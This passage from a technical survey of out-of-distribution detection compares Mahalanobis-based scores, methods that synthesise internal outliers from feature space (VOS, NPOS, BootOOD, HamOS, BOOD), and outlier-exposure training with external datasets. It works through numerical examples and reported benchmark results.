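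### Why a single cluster hides the gap

A detector can miss outliers even in a wide, empty gap if its score has the wrong shape. In the two-cluster example with centres −4 and 4, a single Gaussian fitted to all the data has mean 0 and variance 17, so its density peaks at 0, where there is almost no data.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) describes three scores based on the squared Mahalanobis distance. The marginal score fits one Gaussian to everything, the class-wise score uses the nearest class mean and the spread within classes, and the relative score subtracts the marginal score from the class-wise score. If each cluster is a class, they are:

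| Test point | Marginal | Class-wise | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 64 | 55.5 |

A marginal detector that accepts 95% of the ID data flags scores above about 1.9. It catches 12 but misses 0, because it accepts every number between −5.6 and 5.6. The class-wise detector flags scores above 3.8 and catches both. For OOD inputs from a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 1, the marginal score has an AUROC of about 0.5% and the class-wise score about 99%.

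The problem appears smaller in experiments on real images. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compares the marginal and class-wise scores on the features of trained image classifiers and finds that they perform almost equally well. The marginal score also detects outliers effectively when it uses only directions in which the ID features vary little, although these directions contribute little to classification.

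This is probably because the OOD images in those tests differ from the ID data in directions other than the one that separates the classes. Suppose the two clusters lie in a plane and have a vertical standard deviation of 0.1. The point (0, 0.5) is horizontally midway between them, but its height alone adds 25 to both squared distances, so both detectors flag it. A single Gaussian misses a gap outlier only if the outlier is ordinary in every other direction.

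### Different detectors miss different outliers

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, tested four kinds of score on a toy problem. The ID data was two classes of points, each shaped like a half-moon, and the OOD data was three clusters:

- Cluster A was far from all the training data.
- Cluster B was far from each class, but not from the training data as a whole when a single Gaussian described it.
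- Cluster C was near the boundary between the classes.

They computed the scores from a small network's features and set each threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs.

| Score | Clusters it fails to detect | OOD inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from all training data, as one Gaussian | B and C | 39.1% |
| Top-class probability | A | 60.9% |
| Poor fit to the main directions of each class | C | 80.9% |
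| Disagreement among the labels of nearby training points | A and B | 15.0% |

The failures follow from what each score measures. Points in A are far from the boundary, so the classifier is confident about them. Points in A and B can be far from their nearest neighbours, but those neighbours still share a label. Detection was 15.0% with the label score alone. It rose to 54.1% after adding the single-Gaussian distance, 95.9% after also adding the class-wise fit, and 99.5% after also adding the top-class probability.

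Kaur and colleagues chose these clusters to expose particular failures, so the percentages don't predict performance on real data. They also tested a weighted sum of four similar scores on images. To set the weights, they trained a small classifier on ID images and adversarially altered copies of them, a type of internal outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the weighted sum detected 85.9% of house-number images on one network, while a Mahalanobis detector detected 72.9%. But with house numbers as the ID data, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on two sets of ordinary photographs.

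In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the OOD class lies between two ID classes. One ID class is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5), plus six stray points near (−0.8, −0.8). The other is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). Both rings have a radius of 2.5. The ten OOD points are near (0, 0). Half of the ID points are for training and half for testing.

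| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top-class probability of a linear classifier | 100% |
| Distance to the nearest training point | 32.5% |
| Average squared distance to each class, taking the smaller | 100% |
| Average squared distance to each class, averaged over both | 0% |

The stray ID points distort the nearest-neighbour score. They are only about 1.1 from the centre of the OOD cluster, while neighbouring points on the first ring are 1.7 apart. Setting aside half of the ring's points for testing widens those gaps further. Many ID test points are therefore further from the training data than the OOD points. Averaging over a whole class reduces the influence of the strays.

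Averaging over both classes brings back the single-Gaussian problem. An input's average squared distance to the points in a class is its squared distance to the class mean plus a constant. Averaging this over both classes ranks inputs by their distance from the midpoint between the two means, so the OOD points in the middle look the most normal.

The classifier succeeds because these outliers are close to its decision boundary. In another toy dataset by Tajwar and colleagues, the OOD points are beyond one of the ID classes, far from the boundary. The classifier has an AUROC of 0% there, and the nearest-neighbour score has an AUROC of 100%. A gap inside a single class can also be far from any boundary, so low confidence isn't a reliable sign of a gap outlier.

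### What training outliers can change

Training on outliers can correct the score in a gap between clusters. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that when training and test outliers come from the same distribution, the best familiarity score is $q(x)$, the probability that $x$ is ID rather than an outlier. Suppose a detector for the two-cluster data also trains on an equal number of outliers from a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 1. Ideal training gives $q(0) \approx 0.0003$ and $q(4) \approx 0.9993$, so the point in the gap, previously scored as the most normal input, is now scored as a clear outlier.

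They can't remove true overlap. With ID inputs centred at 0 and outliers centred at 1, ideal training gives

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,x-1/2}}$$

which is 0.62 at 0 and 0.38 at 1. Its AUROC is 76%, up from 64% for a detector that knows only the ID density, and more outliers can't raise it further. If the test outliers are centred at −1 instead, the same detector has an AUROC of 24%, so the wrong outliers can be worse than none. How well training carries over to other outliers depends partly on how diverse the training outliers are, and a formal bound describes this.

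Distributions that are separate in the input can still overlap in a network's features. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) held out a quarter of the classes in a dataset as OOD data, such as some of the expressions in a set of photographs of faces. On the faces, the top-class probability of a classifier trained with labels had an AUROC of 70.8%, while six scores from models trained without labels had AUROCs from 46.1% to 55.3%. The expressions are visible in the photographs, but training without labels does little to make a network represent them.

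Training on labels doesn't always give a network the features it needs to detect outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Training with outliers could help by rewarding the network for learning features that separate dogs from cats.

Even when the network is fixed, outliers can be used to identify which features help detection. Using several ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis score on all features with a version that used OOD data to choose the most useful directions. Choosing directions this way raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Even a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features couldn't fully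 separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for these features, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

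## How internal outliers are made from the training data

Methods that make internal outliers from images usually work on feature vectors, because a few hundred numbers are easier to model than every pixel. The starting point and the distance moved from it determine whether an outlier falls between classes or on the outer edge of the data. Some methods then decode the outlier into an image.

### Sampling the edge of each class

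VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, is an early method that later ones usually take as a baseline. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a separate mean $\mu_k$ for class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. They draw points from each Gaussian and keep the improbable ones:

$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma), \qquad \text{keep } v \text{ if } \mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma) < \epsilon$$

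The method sets $\epsilon$ by drawing 10,000 points from each class's Gaussian and keeping only the least likely one. Because the features change as the network trains, it re-estimates the Gaussians throughout training from the most recent 1,000 features of each class. A small added network estimates the probability that a feature vector is ID, and training lowers this probability for the outliers and raises it for ID data.

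In the earlier two-cluster example, with centres at −4 and 4 and variance 1, the least likely of 10,000 draws is usually about 4 away from its centre. The class at 4 therefore produces outliers equally often near 0, in the gap between the clusters, and near 8, on the outer edge. In many dimensions, a random direction rarely points towards another class, so most VOS outliers probably land on the outer edge. With 512 Gaussian features, the least likely of 10,000 draws is also only about 12% further from the mean than a typical draw.

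Real features may not be Gaussian, and the density test uses only the class the point came from. If the two centres were at 0 and 4, half of the first class's outliers would land near 4, in the middle of the second class.

Du and colleagues compared VOS with other sources of outliers for an object detector, with PASCAL VOC photographs as the ID data and COCO photographs as the OOD data. VOS reached an AUROC of 88.7%, and pure Gaussian noise, used as outlier features, reached 86.0%. An energy score, which needs no outliers, reached 83.7%. ID features with added noise reached only 68.0%, which is worse than using no outliers, probably because many of them stayed too close to real data.

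### Starting from isolated ID points

NPOS (non-parametric outlier synthesis) drops the Gaussian model of each class. Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, measure how isolated a point is by $d_k$, its distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the ID features. They select the ID features with the largest $d_k$, scatter candidates around each selected feature $z_i$, and keep the most isolated candidate:

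$$v_1, \dots, v_p \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I), \qquad v^{*} = \arg\max_{v_j}\, d_k(v_j)$$

Suppose the ID features are the numbers −5, −4.5, −4, −3.5, −2, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, and $k = 2$. The point −2 has its second-nearest neighbour at −4, so $d_2 = 2$. No other point has a $d_2$ above 1, so the algorithm selects −2. Adding random noise might give these three candidates:

| Candidate | Second-nearest ID feature | $d_2$ |
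|---|---|---|
| −3.1 | −4 | 0.9 |
| −1.2 | −3.5 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | −3.5 | 3.1 |

The algorithm keeps −0.4, which lies in the gap. If the isolated point had been −7, the outlier would probably have landed on the outer edge. NPOS outliers can therefore land in the gap or on the outer edge, depending on where the isolated ID points are.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID data. They also varied the classification loss. One version was ordinary cross-entropy, and the other pulls the features of each class into a compact cluster. FPR95, averaged over four OOD datasets, was:

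| Outliers | Cross-entropy | Compact-cluster loss |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

NPOS outliers improve on VOS outliers by nine percentage points with the compact loss, but by little more than one with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy comparison is less controlled because VOS also used its own detection score. Still, how the outliers are made seems to matter much more when the classes are compact, perhaps because the points at the edge are then easier to identify.

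### Starting between two classes

BootOOD takes two ID features from different classes and mixes them. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, use the rule

$$h_{\text{out}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha), \quad y_i \ne y_j$$

where $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the class labels. Zhan and colleagues' blends of sentence features, mentioned earlier, follow the same idea. The result always lies on the line between two ID features, so it lands in the gap, unless $\lambda$ is close to 0 or 1 or another class is in the way.

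Wang and colleagues rely on neural collapse to keep other classes out of the way. Late in training, the features of each class often shrink to a tight cluster, and the class means end up equally far from the overall mean, at equal angles to each other. With $C$ classes whose means are all at distance $m$ from the overall mean, the cosine of that angle is $-1/(C-1)$, and a mixture of two class means lies at distance

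$$m\sqrt{1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{C}{C-1}}$$

from the overall mean. With ten classes, an equal mixture is at $0.67m$. It is about $0.75m$ from each of the two class means that went into it, and $1.29m$ from every other class mean, so it can't fall into a third class. A mixture with $\lambda = 0.95$ is only about $0.07m$ from one class mean, and the algorithm has no step that discards it. A larger $\alpha$ makes such mixtures rarer.

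The formula suggests that a feature's distance from the overall mean can indicate whether it is unfamiliar. An auxiliary part of the network therefore learns to place the mixtures closer to the overall mean than ID features are. However, the published algorithm first rescales each mixture to length 1, which removes much of the shortening that the formula predicts, so it is unclear how much of the method's success the formula explains.

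The main results cover only near-OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, BootOOD reached an FPR95 of 51.0% and an AUROC of 83.1%, compared with 67.1% and 74.4% for NPOS. On 200 ImageNet classes, its FPR95 was 53.0%, compared with 57.1% for LogitNorm, which changes the classification loss and uses no outliers. Feature length was the best detection score on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 43.1%, worse than chance. The CIFAR-100 result above uses the entropy of the class prediction instead. The outliers evidently helped the classifier detect OOD inputs, but not simply by making OOD features shorter.

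HamOS also starts in the gap, at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes, but then moves away from it. Li and Zhang scale all features to length 1, so they lie on a sphere. For classes $u$ and $v$, they define how far out a point $z$ is as

$$P(z) = \tfrac12\big(d_k(z;\, u) + d_k(z;\, v)\big)$$

which averages the distances to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in each class. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, then gives the point a random push and lets it glide along the sphere, with the slope of $\ln P$ bending its path towards larger values. Each round has three small steps, and the point's position after each of five rounds becomes an outlier. One starting point therefore yields outliers at several distances, from the gap outwards.

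But a point in the gap between classes can have the same average distance to the class centres as a point at one of those centres. In the two-cluster example, the point 0 is in the gap, 4 away from both centres. The point 4 is itself a centre, 0 away from one centre and 8 from the other, so its average is also 4. HamOS therefore needs a separate check that a new point hasn't moved into a class.

Li and Zhang compared HamOS with CIDER, a loss that makes classes compact and spreads them apart. HamOS also uses this loss but adds the outliers and an ordinary classification loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers. Averaged over five OOD datasets, HamOS had an FPR95 of 10.5% on CIFAR-10 and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 16.3% and 49.6% for CIDER alone and 14.4% and 51.4% for NPOS. On the full ImageNet-1K, HamOS had an FPR95 of 44.6%, only 1.4 percentage points lower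 than VOS.

On CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 13.8% with one round to 10.5% with five. This fits the idea that outliers at several distances help, but more rounds also produce more outliers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Crossing a decision boundary and decoding the result

*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) describes Dream-OOD, which uses a diffusion model to turn feature vectors into images. Dream-OOD first trains an image encoder so that each image's features match the text embedding of its class name. It then samples low-likelihood points in this shared space and gives them to a text-to-image diffusion model in place of a class name.

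Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that a low-likelihood point isn't necessarily near the decision boundary between classes, where they expect outliers to be most informative. BOOD keeps the encoder and the diffusion model but chooses the points differently. It repeatedly moves an ID feature $z$ with label $y$ in the direction that increases the classification loss $\ell$:

$$z \leftarrow z + 0.015\cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

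BOOD changes each feature in steps. Each step moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient up or down by 0.015. BOOD measures a feature's distance from the boundary by counting the steps until the predicted class changes. It selects the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, moves them across the boundary, and takes two more steps. Stable Diffusion then turns the resulting features into 1,000 images per class.

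These outliers land just past the boundary between two classes. If the classes are well separated, the outliers fall in the gap between them. If the classes overlap, the features closest to the boundary may belong to ordinary images that are hard to classify, and moving them a short distance may leave them among the features of other ordinary images.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, BOOD reduced the average FPR95 from Dream-OOD's 40.3% to 10.7% and raised AUROC from 90.2% to 97.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes, the gains were much smaller, with FPR95 falling from 38.8% to 35.4% and AUROC rising from 92.0% to 92.4%. Liao and colleagues also tried zero to five extra steps after the crossing and found that two worked best. They suggest that with fewer steps the outlier may stay too close to its original class, while with more it may enter another one.

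BOOD's outliers are internal because each begins as an ID feature. But Stable Diffusion, which generates the images, was trained on a large collection of other images, so the outliers also contain information from outside the ID data. Liao and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on data very different from Stable Diffusion's training data.

The last decoding step can be skipped. In *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion*, Gao, He and Pu (2024) select isolated ID features much as NPOS does and give them to Stable Diffusion, but they train directly on its compressed internal representation instead of the finished picture. They need only a small batch of outliers. Their average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 51.3%, compared with 60.3% for VOS. A plain nearest-neighbour score reached 52.4% without any outlier training, so the practical gain was small.

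### False outliers and the filters against them

All these methods can place an outlier on real ID data. The network then learns to reject valid inputs, just as it does when external outliers contain ID images. But false internal outliers can be more concentrated. In the VOS example with classes centred at 0 and 4, a quarter of all outliers land close to 4. If training uses equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, an ideally trained classifier gives $q(4) \approx 0.36$, so it would classify the centre of the second class as more likely to be an outlier than ID. In many dimensions, outliers should land this close to the centre of another class much less often.

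An ablation by Liao and colleagues shows how severe the damage can be. They trained detectors on three sets of decoded images, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data:

| Features that the images came from | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ID features near the boundary, not moved | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Random ID features, moved across the boundary | 44.3% | 89.8% |
| ID features near the boundary, moved across it | 10.7% | 97.4% |

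The images in the first row came from unaltered ID features, so they were false outliers. The detector trained on them nearly always rated a real ID image as less familiar than an OOD image. Classification accuracy was still 76.5%, close to the full method's 77.6%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

NPOS keeps only the candidate furthest from the ID data, but that candidate may still be close to it. If the three candidates around −2 had been −3.6, −3.1 and −2.7, the algorithm would have kept −3.1, which has a $d_2$ of 0.9. Five of the ten real ID features have a larger $d_2$. Sampling more candidates makes this less likely, and so does using a moderate noise level. Tao and colleagues found that performance barely changed across moderate values of $\sigma^2$ but fell when it was too large. They attribute the drop to outliers overlapping with ID data.

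HamOS compares each new point with the midpoint where its chain started, and accepts it only if

$$\ln P_{\text{ID}}(z) < \ln P_{\text{ID}}(\text{midpoint}) + \delta$$

where $P_{\text{ID}}$ is the highest estimated probability for any ID class. With the default $\delta = 0.1$, a point can be at most about 1.1 times as probable as the midpoint. The filter therefore assumes that the midpoint is itself a good outlier. If a third class happened to lie there, the filter would accept points inside that class.

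Li and Zhang tested five values of $\delta$ from 0 to 0.2. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 12.5% at both ends and 10.5% at the default. They explain that a small $\delta$ lets in false outliers and a large one rejects too many points. In their formula, however, a larger $\delta$ makes the filter more lenient, so the explanation seems reversed. On CIFAR-100, the default was again best, but FPR95 rose and fell irregularly across the other values. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how far outliers should be from the ID data.

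Another approach is to reduce the influence of the remaining false outliers on training. *OVOR* (2024), which adapts NPOS to networks that learn new classes in stages, replaces a squared loss with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. A false outlier resembles the training data, so the network gives it a score far from the target for outliers. If the error is 5, the squared loss is 25, while a Huber loss that becomes linear at 1 is 4.5.

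None of these filters can keep generated outliers away from valid inputs that are missing from the training set, such as the dog breeds mentioned earlier. A rule that selects points far from the training data may even make outliers more likely to fall near those inputs.

### Comparing the methods

VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD are now mainly baselines. HamOS had a lower average FPR95 than VOS and NPOS on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, and BOOD beat all three older methods on CIFAR-100 and on 100 ImageNet classes. How large these improvements are is harder to say, because the baselines vary so much between papers. The table gives average FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data:

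| Results from | VOS | NPOS | Nearest-neighbour score, no outliers | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 74.0% | 46.7% | 74.3% | 10.7% (BOOD) |
| Li and Zhang | 58.6% | 51.4% | 57.0% | 46.7% (HamOS) |
| Gao and colleagues | 60.3% | 91.8% | 52.4% | 51.3% |

The test sets differ somewhat, but that can hardly explain why NPOS ranges from 47% to 92%. Training has a large effect. When Li and Zhang trained NPOS from scratch for 100 epochs, its FPR95 was 77.6%, compared with 51.4% when they fine-tuned a pretrained network. The ranking of the older methods can change too. On ImageNet-1K, NPOS did better than VOS (37.9% against 43.2%) when Tao and colleagues tested them with CLIP, but worse (50.4% against 46.0%) when Li and Zhang used a standard image network.

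BOOD's figure is much lower than HamOS's, and the two papers used the same type of network and shared four of their five test sets. However, they didn't compare the methods directly, and only BOOD used a pretrained diffusion model. The diffusion model can't be the whole explanation, since Dream-OOD also used one and its figure was still 40.3%. The choice of points near the decision boundary probably matters too, at least on CIFAR-100.

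Most of the test sets for BOOD and HamOS are far-OOD, such as textures and house numbers. Li and Zhang also tested HamOS on near-OOD images. It outperformed every baseline with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, but with CIFAR-100 no method was consistently best.

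## How external outliers are collected and chosen

External outliers usually come from a large dataset assembled for another purpose. They are real inputs, so researchers don't have to model the ID data first, but they do have to choose which dataset to use and which parts of it to train on.

### The original outlier exposure experiments

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images for classifiers of CIFAR images and house numbers. For classifiers of Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 ImageNet classes) and Places365 (photographs of scenes), they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing images also in ImageNet-1K. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia.

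The test outliers came from other sources, such as random noise, textures and, for the house-number classifier, emojis. Each classifier faced all its test sets without being tuned to any of them. With the top-class probability as the score, the average AUROC rose on every ID dataset:

| ID data | Without outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
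| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Questions | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues found that real images worked better than synthetic ones as training outliers for CIFAR-10, although earlier work had assumed that training outliers needed to be synthetic or carefully chosen to lie close to the ID data. Images from an adversarially trained generator raised AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same network on real images raised it to 97.2%. They also tried ID images with added noise, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

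In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, they used some CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. One in six test inputs was an outlier, so guessing would give about 17%. The area was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Using only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, rather than more of that dataset, made almost no difference.

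They also found that the training outliers didn't have to resemble the test outliers. Using photographs of ordinary objects and scenes as training outliers raised the house-number classifier's AUROC on emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. It did help if the training outliers resembled the ID data, and detection improved significantly when they processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the ID text.

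### Keeping the outliers that the model finds hard

Most images in a large random collection look nothing like the ID data, so a network soon learns to flag them. After that, most of the computation in training on a random sample goes to outliers that barely change the network. For example, suppose the network has an extra "unknown" class. If it gives an outlier a probability of 0.99 for that class, the gradient on the class's logit has size 0.01. If it gives a probability of 0.2, the gradient has size 0.8, which is 80 times larger.

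Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, select outliers by how hard the current network finds them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, one training round works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Compute the network's "unknown" probability for each image and sort the images from lowest to highest.
3. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train for one epoch on the ID images and these outliers. For half of each batch, first alter the outliers slightly in the way that most increases the loss.

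The next round draws a new sample and scores it with the updated network, so images that have become easy drop out. For CIFAR-100, the algorithm skips the 200,000 hardest images instead of the 50,000 hardest. Chen and colleagues chose both numbers using a separate validation set. One possible reason to skip the hardest images is that some of them are really ID, which is more likely when the ID data has a hundred classes.

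On unaltered test images, ATOM's FPR95 was 1.7% for CIFAR-10 and 32.3% for CIFAR-100, compared with 3.7% and 49.2% for ordinary OE. Mining probably accounts for most of this improvement, because a version without the adversarial alterations did about as well. Training on easy outliers, chosen starting three quarters of the way down the sorted list, worsened detection on all three ID datasets tested.

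The alterations matter when an attacker changes the test outliers. Under such an attack on CIFAR-10, ordinary OE accepted 99.9% of the outliers as ID, but ATOM accepted only 20.6%. Mining without adversarial training also failed almost completely. Adversarial training without mining had an FPR95 about 24 percentage points higher than ATOM's.

Training a network on hard outliers alone isn't enough. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave hard outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on inputs such as noise. ATOM's six standard test sets contain no pure noise, so its results don't show whether it has the same weakness.

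### Resemblance to the test outliers

80 Million Tiny Images has been withdrawn for ethical reasons, as Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) note in *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*. Many researchers now use a cleaned subset called 300K Random Images.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, compared this subset with YFCC-15M, a much larger collection of photographs. Their first test used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and six other datasets as OOD data. Their second was open-set recognition, where a network trains on some classes and has to flag others, often from the same dataset. The average AUROCs, with the top-class probability as the score, were:

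| Training outliers | Other datasets | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| 300K Random Images | 98.6% | 93.2% |
| YFCC-15M | 97.5% | 87.5% |

Both collections helped on other datasets, but YFCC-15M made detection of unseen classes slightly worse than using no outliers.

Wang and colleagues then measured how far each test set was from the training outliers. One measure was the average distance, in a network's feature space, from each test image to its nearest neighbours among the training outliers. Detection got worse as this distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks. This is a correlation, and a distant test set could be harder for other reasons, but the swap of training outliers also suggests that distance matters.

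At ImageNet scale, the benefit mostly disappeared. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data and the largest logit as the score, the AUROCs were:

| Training outliers | New classes, easy | New classes, hard | Corrupted images | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 75.1% | 67.9% | 86.7% |
| Places | 82.4% | 75.6% | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 79.4% | 72.6% | 64.1% | 82.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that OE struggles at this scale because suitable outliers are hard to find. The results in the table are better for new classes, where outliers from Places helped slightly, than for covariate shift. But on a separate set of bird photographs, these outliers lowered AUROC on the easier unseen species from 88.3% to 79.2%.

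An OOD input's resemblance to the training outliers can matter more for detection than its distance from the ID data. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with OE, using Tiny ImageNet images from 597 other classes as outliers. FPR95 fell from 54.8% to 30.7% on near-OOD data, which included other Tiny ImageNet images, but only from 58.7% to 54.8% on far-OOD data, which included handwritten digits and textures. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, *AOE* used the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K as outliers. AUROC rose from 83.3% to 84.5% on near-OOD data but fell from 90.1% to 88.2% on far-OOD data.

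These results seem to conflict with the finding that ordinary photographs help a network detect emojis, but the variety of the ID data may explain the difference. House numbers look alike, so a varied collection of outliers can cover the ways other images differ from them, and a network that learns to accept only digits will also reject emojis. ImageNet's thousand classes include much of what people photograph, and an image can be unfamiliar relative to them in many different ways.

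The network also affects the result. With 300K Random Images as outliers and CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Wang and colleagues saw AUROC rise only from 78.7% to 79.6% on ResNet-18. Lei and colleagues used the same outliers with a Wide ResNet and saw a rise from 74.7% to 89.8%. Wan and colleagues tested both types of network, and OE reached a far-OOD AUROC of 81.4% with ResNet-18 and 88.9% with a Wide ResNet. A weak result with one network therefore doesn't show that a set of outliers is unsuitable.

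### ID images among the outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in more than half of the Places and Species images. They also checked the new classes that Wang and colleagues used and found that 53.4% of the images in the easy set and 41.6% in the hard set were actually ID.

Contamination limits the AUROC a detector can reach. If 53.4% of the "OOD" images scored like ordinary ID images, a detector that separated all the others perfectly would still have an AUROC of only about 73%. The measured 80.3% is higher, so many of these images probably look less familiar than typical ImageNet photographs even though they contain a known object.

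Contaminated test sets can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Species sample, FPR95 fell by 33.2 percentage points for a Mahalanobis detector and by 25.6 points for the top-class probability.

Filtering by class name can leave in-distribution images among the outliers. The larger ImageNet has a class called "police dog", which is not listed as a type of any other dog but mostly shows German shepherds, an ImageNet-1K class. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a clean and challenging test set requires checking every image by hand, which they did for 5,879 images. This is hardly practical for training sets with hundreds of thousands of images, so several methods try to reduce the harm from leftover in-distribution images automatically.

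Lei and colleagues start from the observation that even genuine outliers share features with ID classes. For example, a car's headlights can look like a cat's eyes. They argue that OE treats such features as noise when it pushes every class towards the same probability. Their method, MVOL, instead gives class $i$ the target

$$t_i = \min\big(f_i(x'),\, \epsilon\big)$$

where $f_i(x')$ is the current prediction for the outlier. A probability above the cap $\epsilon$ gets $\epsilon$ as its target, and a smaller one keeps its current value. The gradient on the logit of class $i$ is $f_i \sum_n t_n - t_i$.

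Suppose there are four classes and $\epsilon$ is 0.3. If an outlier gets the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04), the gradient on the top logit is 0.12, compared with 0.45 under OE. If an ID image that is in the collection by accident gets the prediction (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the gradient is only 0.02, compared with 0.72 under OE. MVOL therefore barely lowers the network's confidence on such images.

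Lei and colleagues tested this by splitting CIFAR-10 in half. One half was the ID training data, and the other supplied ID images to mix into outliers from CIFAR-100. Both methods used the largest logit as the score:

| ID share of the outlier set | OE AUROC | MVOL AUROC | OE accuracy | MVOL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.6% | 96.2% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 91.6% |
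| 30% | 92.6% | 95.9% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 90.2% | 95.2% | 88.0% | 90.8% |

Without outliers, AUROC was 89.8% and accuracy was 91.4%. At 50% contamination, OE therefore barely improved detection and lowered accuracy by more than three points, while MVOL kept most of the benefit.

The formula that makes MVOL robust also gives a gradient close to zero for a genuine outlier that the network confidently mistakes for a known class, so MVOL barely corrects the mistake. ATOM instead concentrates on outliers that the network tends to accept. Neither method can distinguish a hard outlier from a hidden ID image by the network's output alone, so which method is better probably depends on how clean the collection is.

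*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (PSA) sorts the mixed auxiliary images into groups by a familiarity score, $s(x) = \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$. Larger logits give a higher score. After 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 alone, the method sets two thresholds at the 30th and 90th percentiles of the labelled images' scores. Auxiliary images above the upper threshold join the ID data under their predicted class, and those below the lower threshold become outliers. The method ignores the rest for that epoch, then scores all the auxiliary images again in the next one. At the end, it retrains the network with the final selection.

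The lower threshold isn't very strict. If hidden ID images scored like the labelled ones, about 30% of them would be treated as outliers at first. But the method would ignore another 60%, which a two-way split would have to label as either ID or outliers.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Tiny ImageNet as the mixed collection, PSA had an FPR95 of 13.1%, compared with 50.5% for OE and 46.0% for ordinary training without outliers. Removing the ignored group raised PSA's FPR95 to 20.5%. Adding too many images to the ID data did much more harm. With the lower threshold at the 2nd percentile, lowering the upper threshold from the 90th percentile to the 60th raised FPR95 from 23.9% to 87.4%, presumably because many real outliers were then labeled as ID.

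### Dataset shortcuts

Even a clean set of outliers can lead a network to learn the wrong distinction. Suppose all the ID photographs are sharp and all the outliers are blurry. The network can then reduce the training loss to nearly zero by detecting blur. In use, it would accept a sharp photograph of an unknown animal and flag a blurry photograph of a known one. Real datasets differ in less obvious ways, such as resolution, cropping and compression, but a network can learn those differences too.

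Hendrycks and colleagues described this risk in 2018. They explained that if they did not preprocess the Wikipedia sentences, the text classifier could use easy cues to tell the two datasets apart, which made it a weaker detector.

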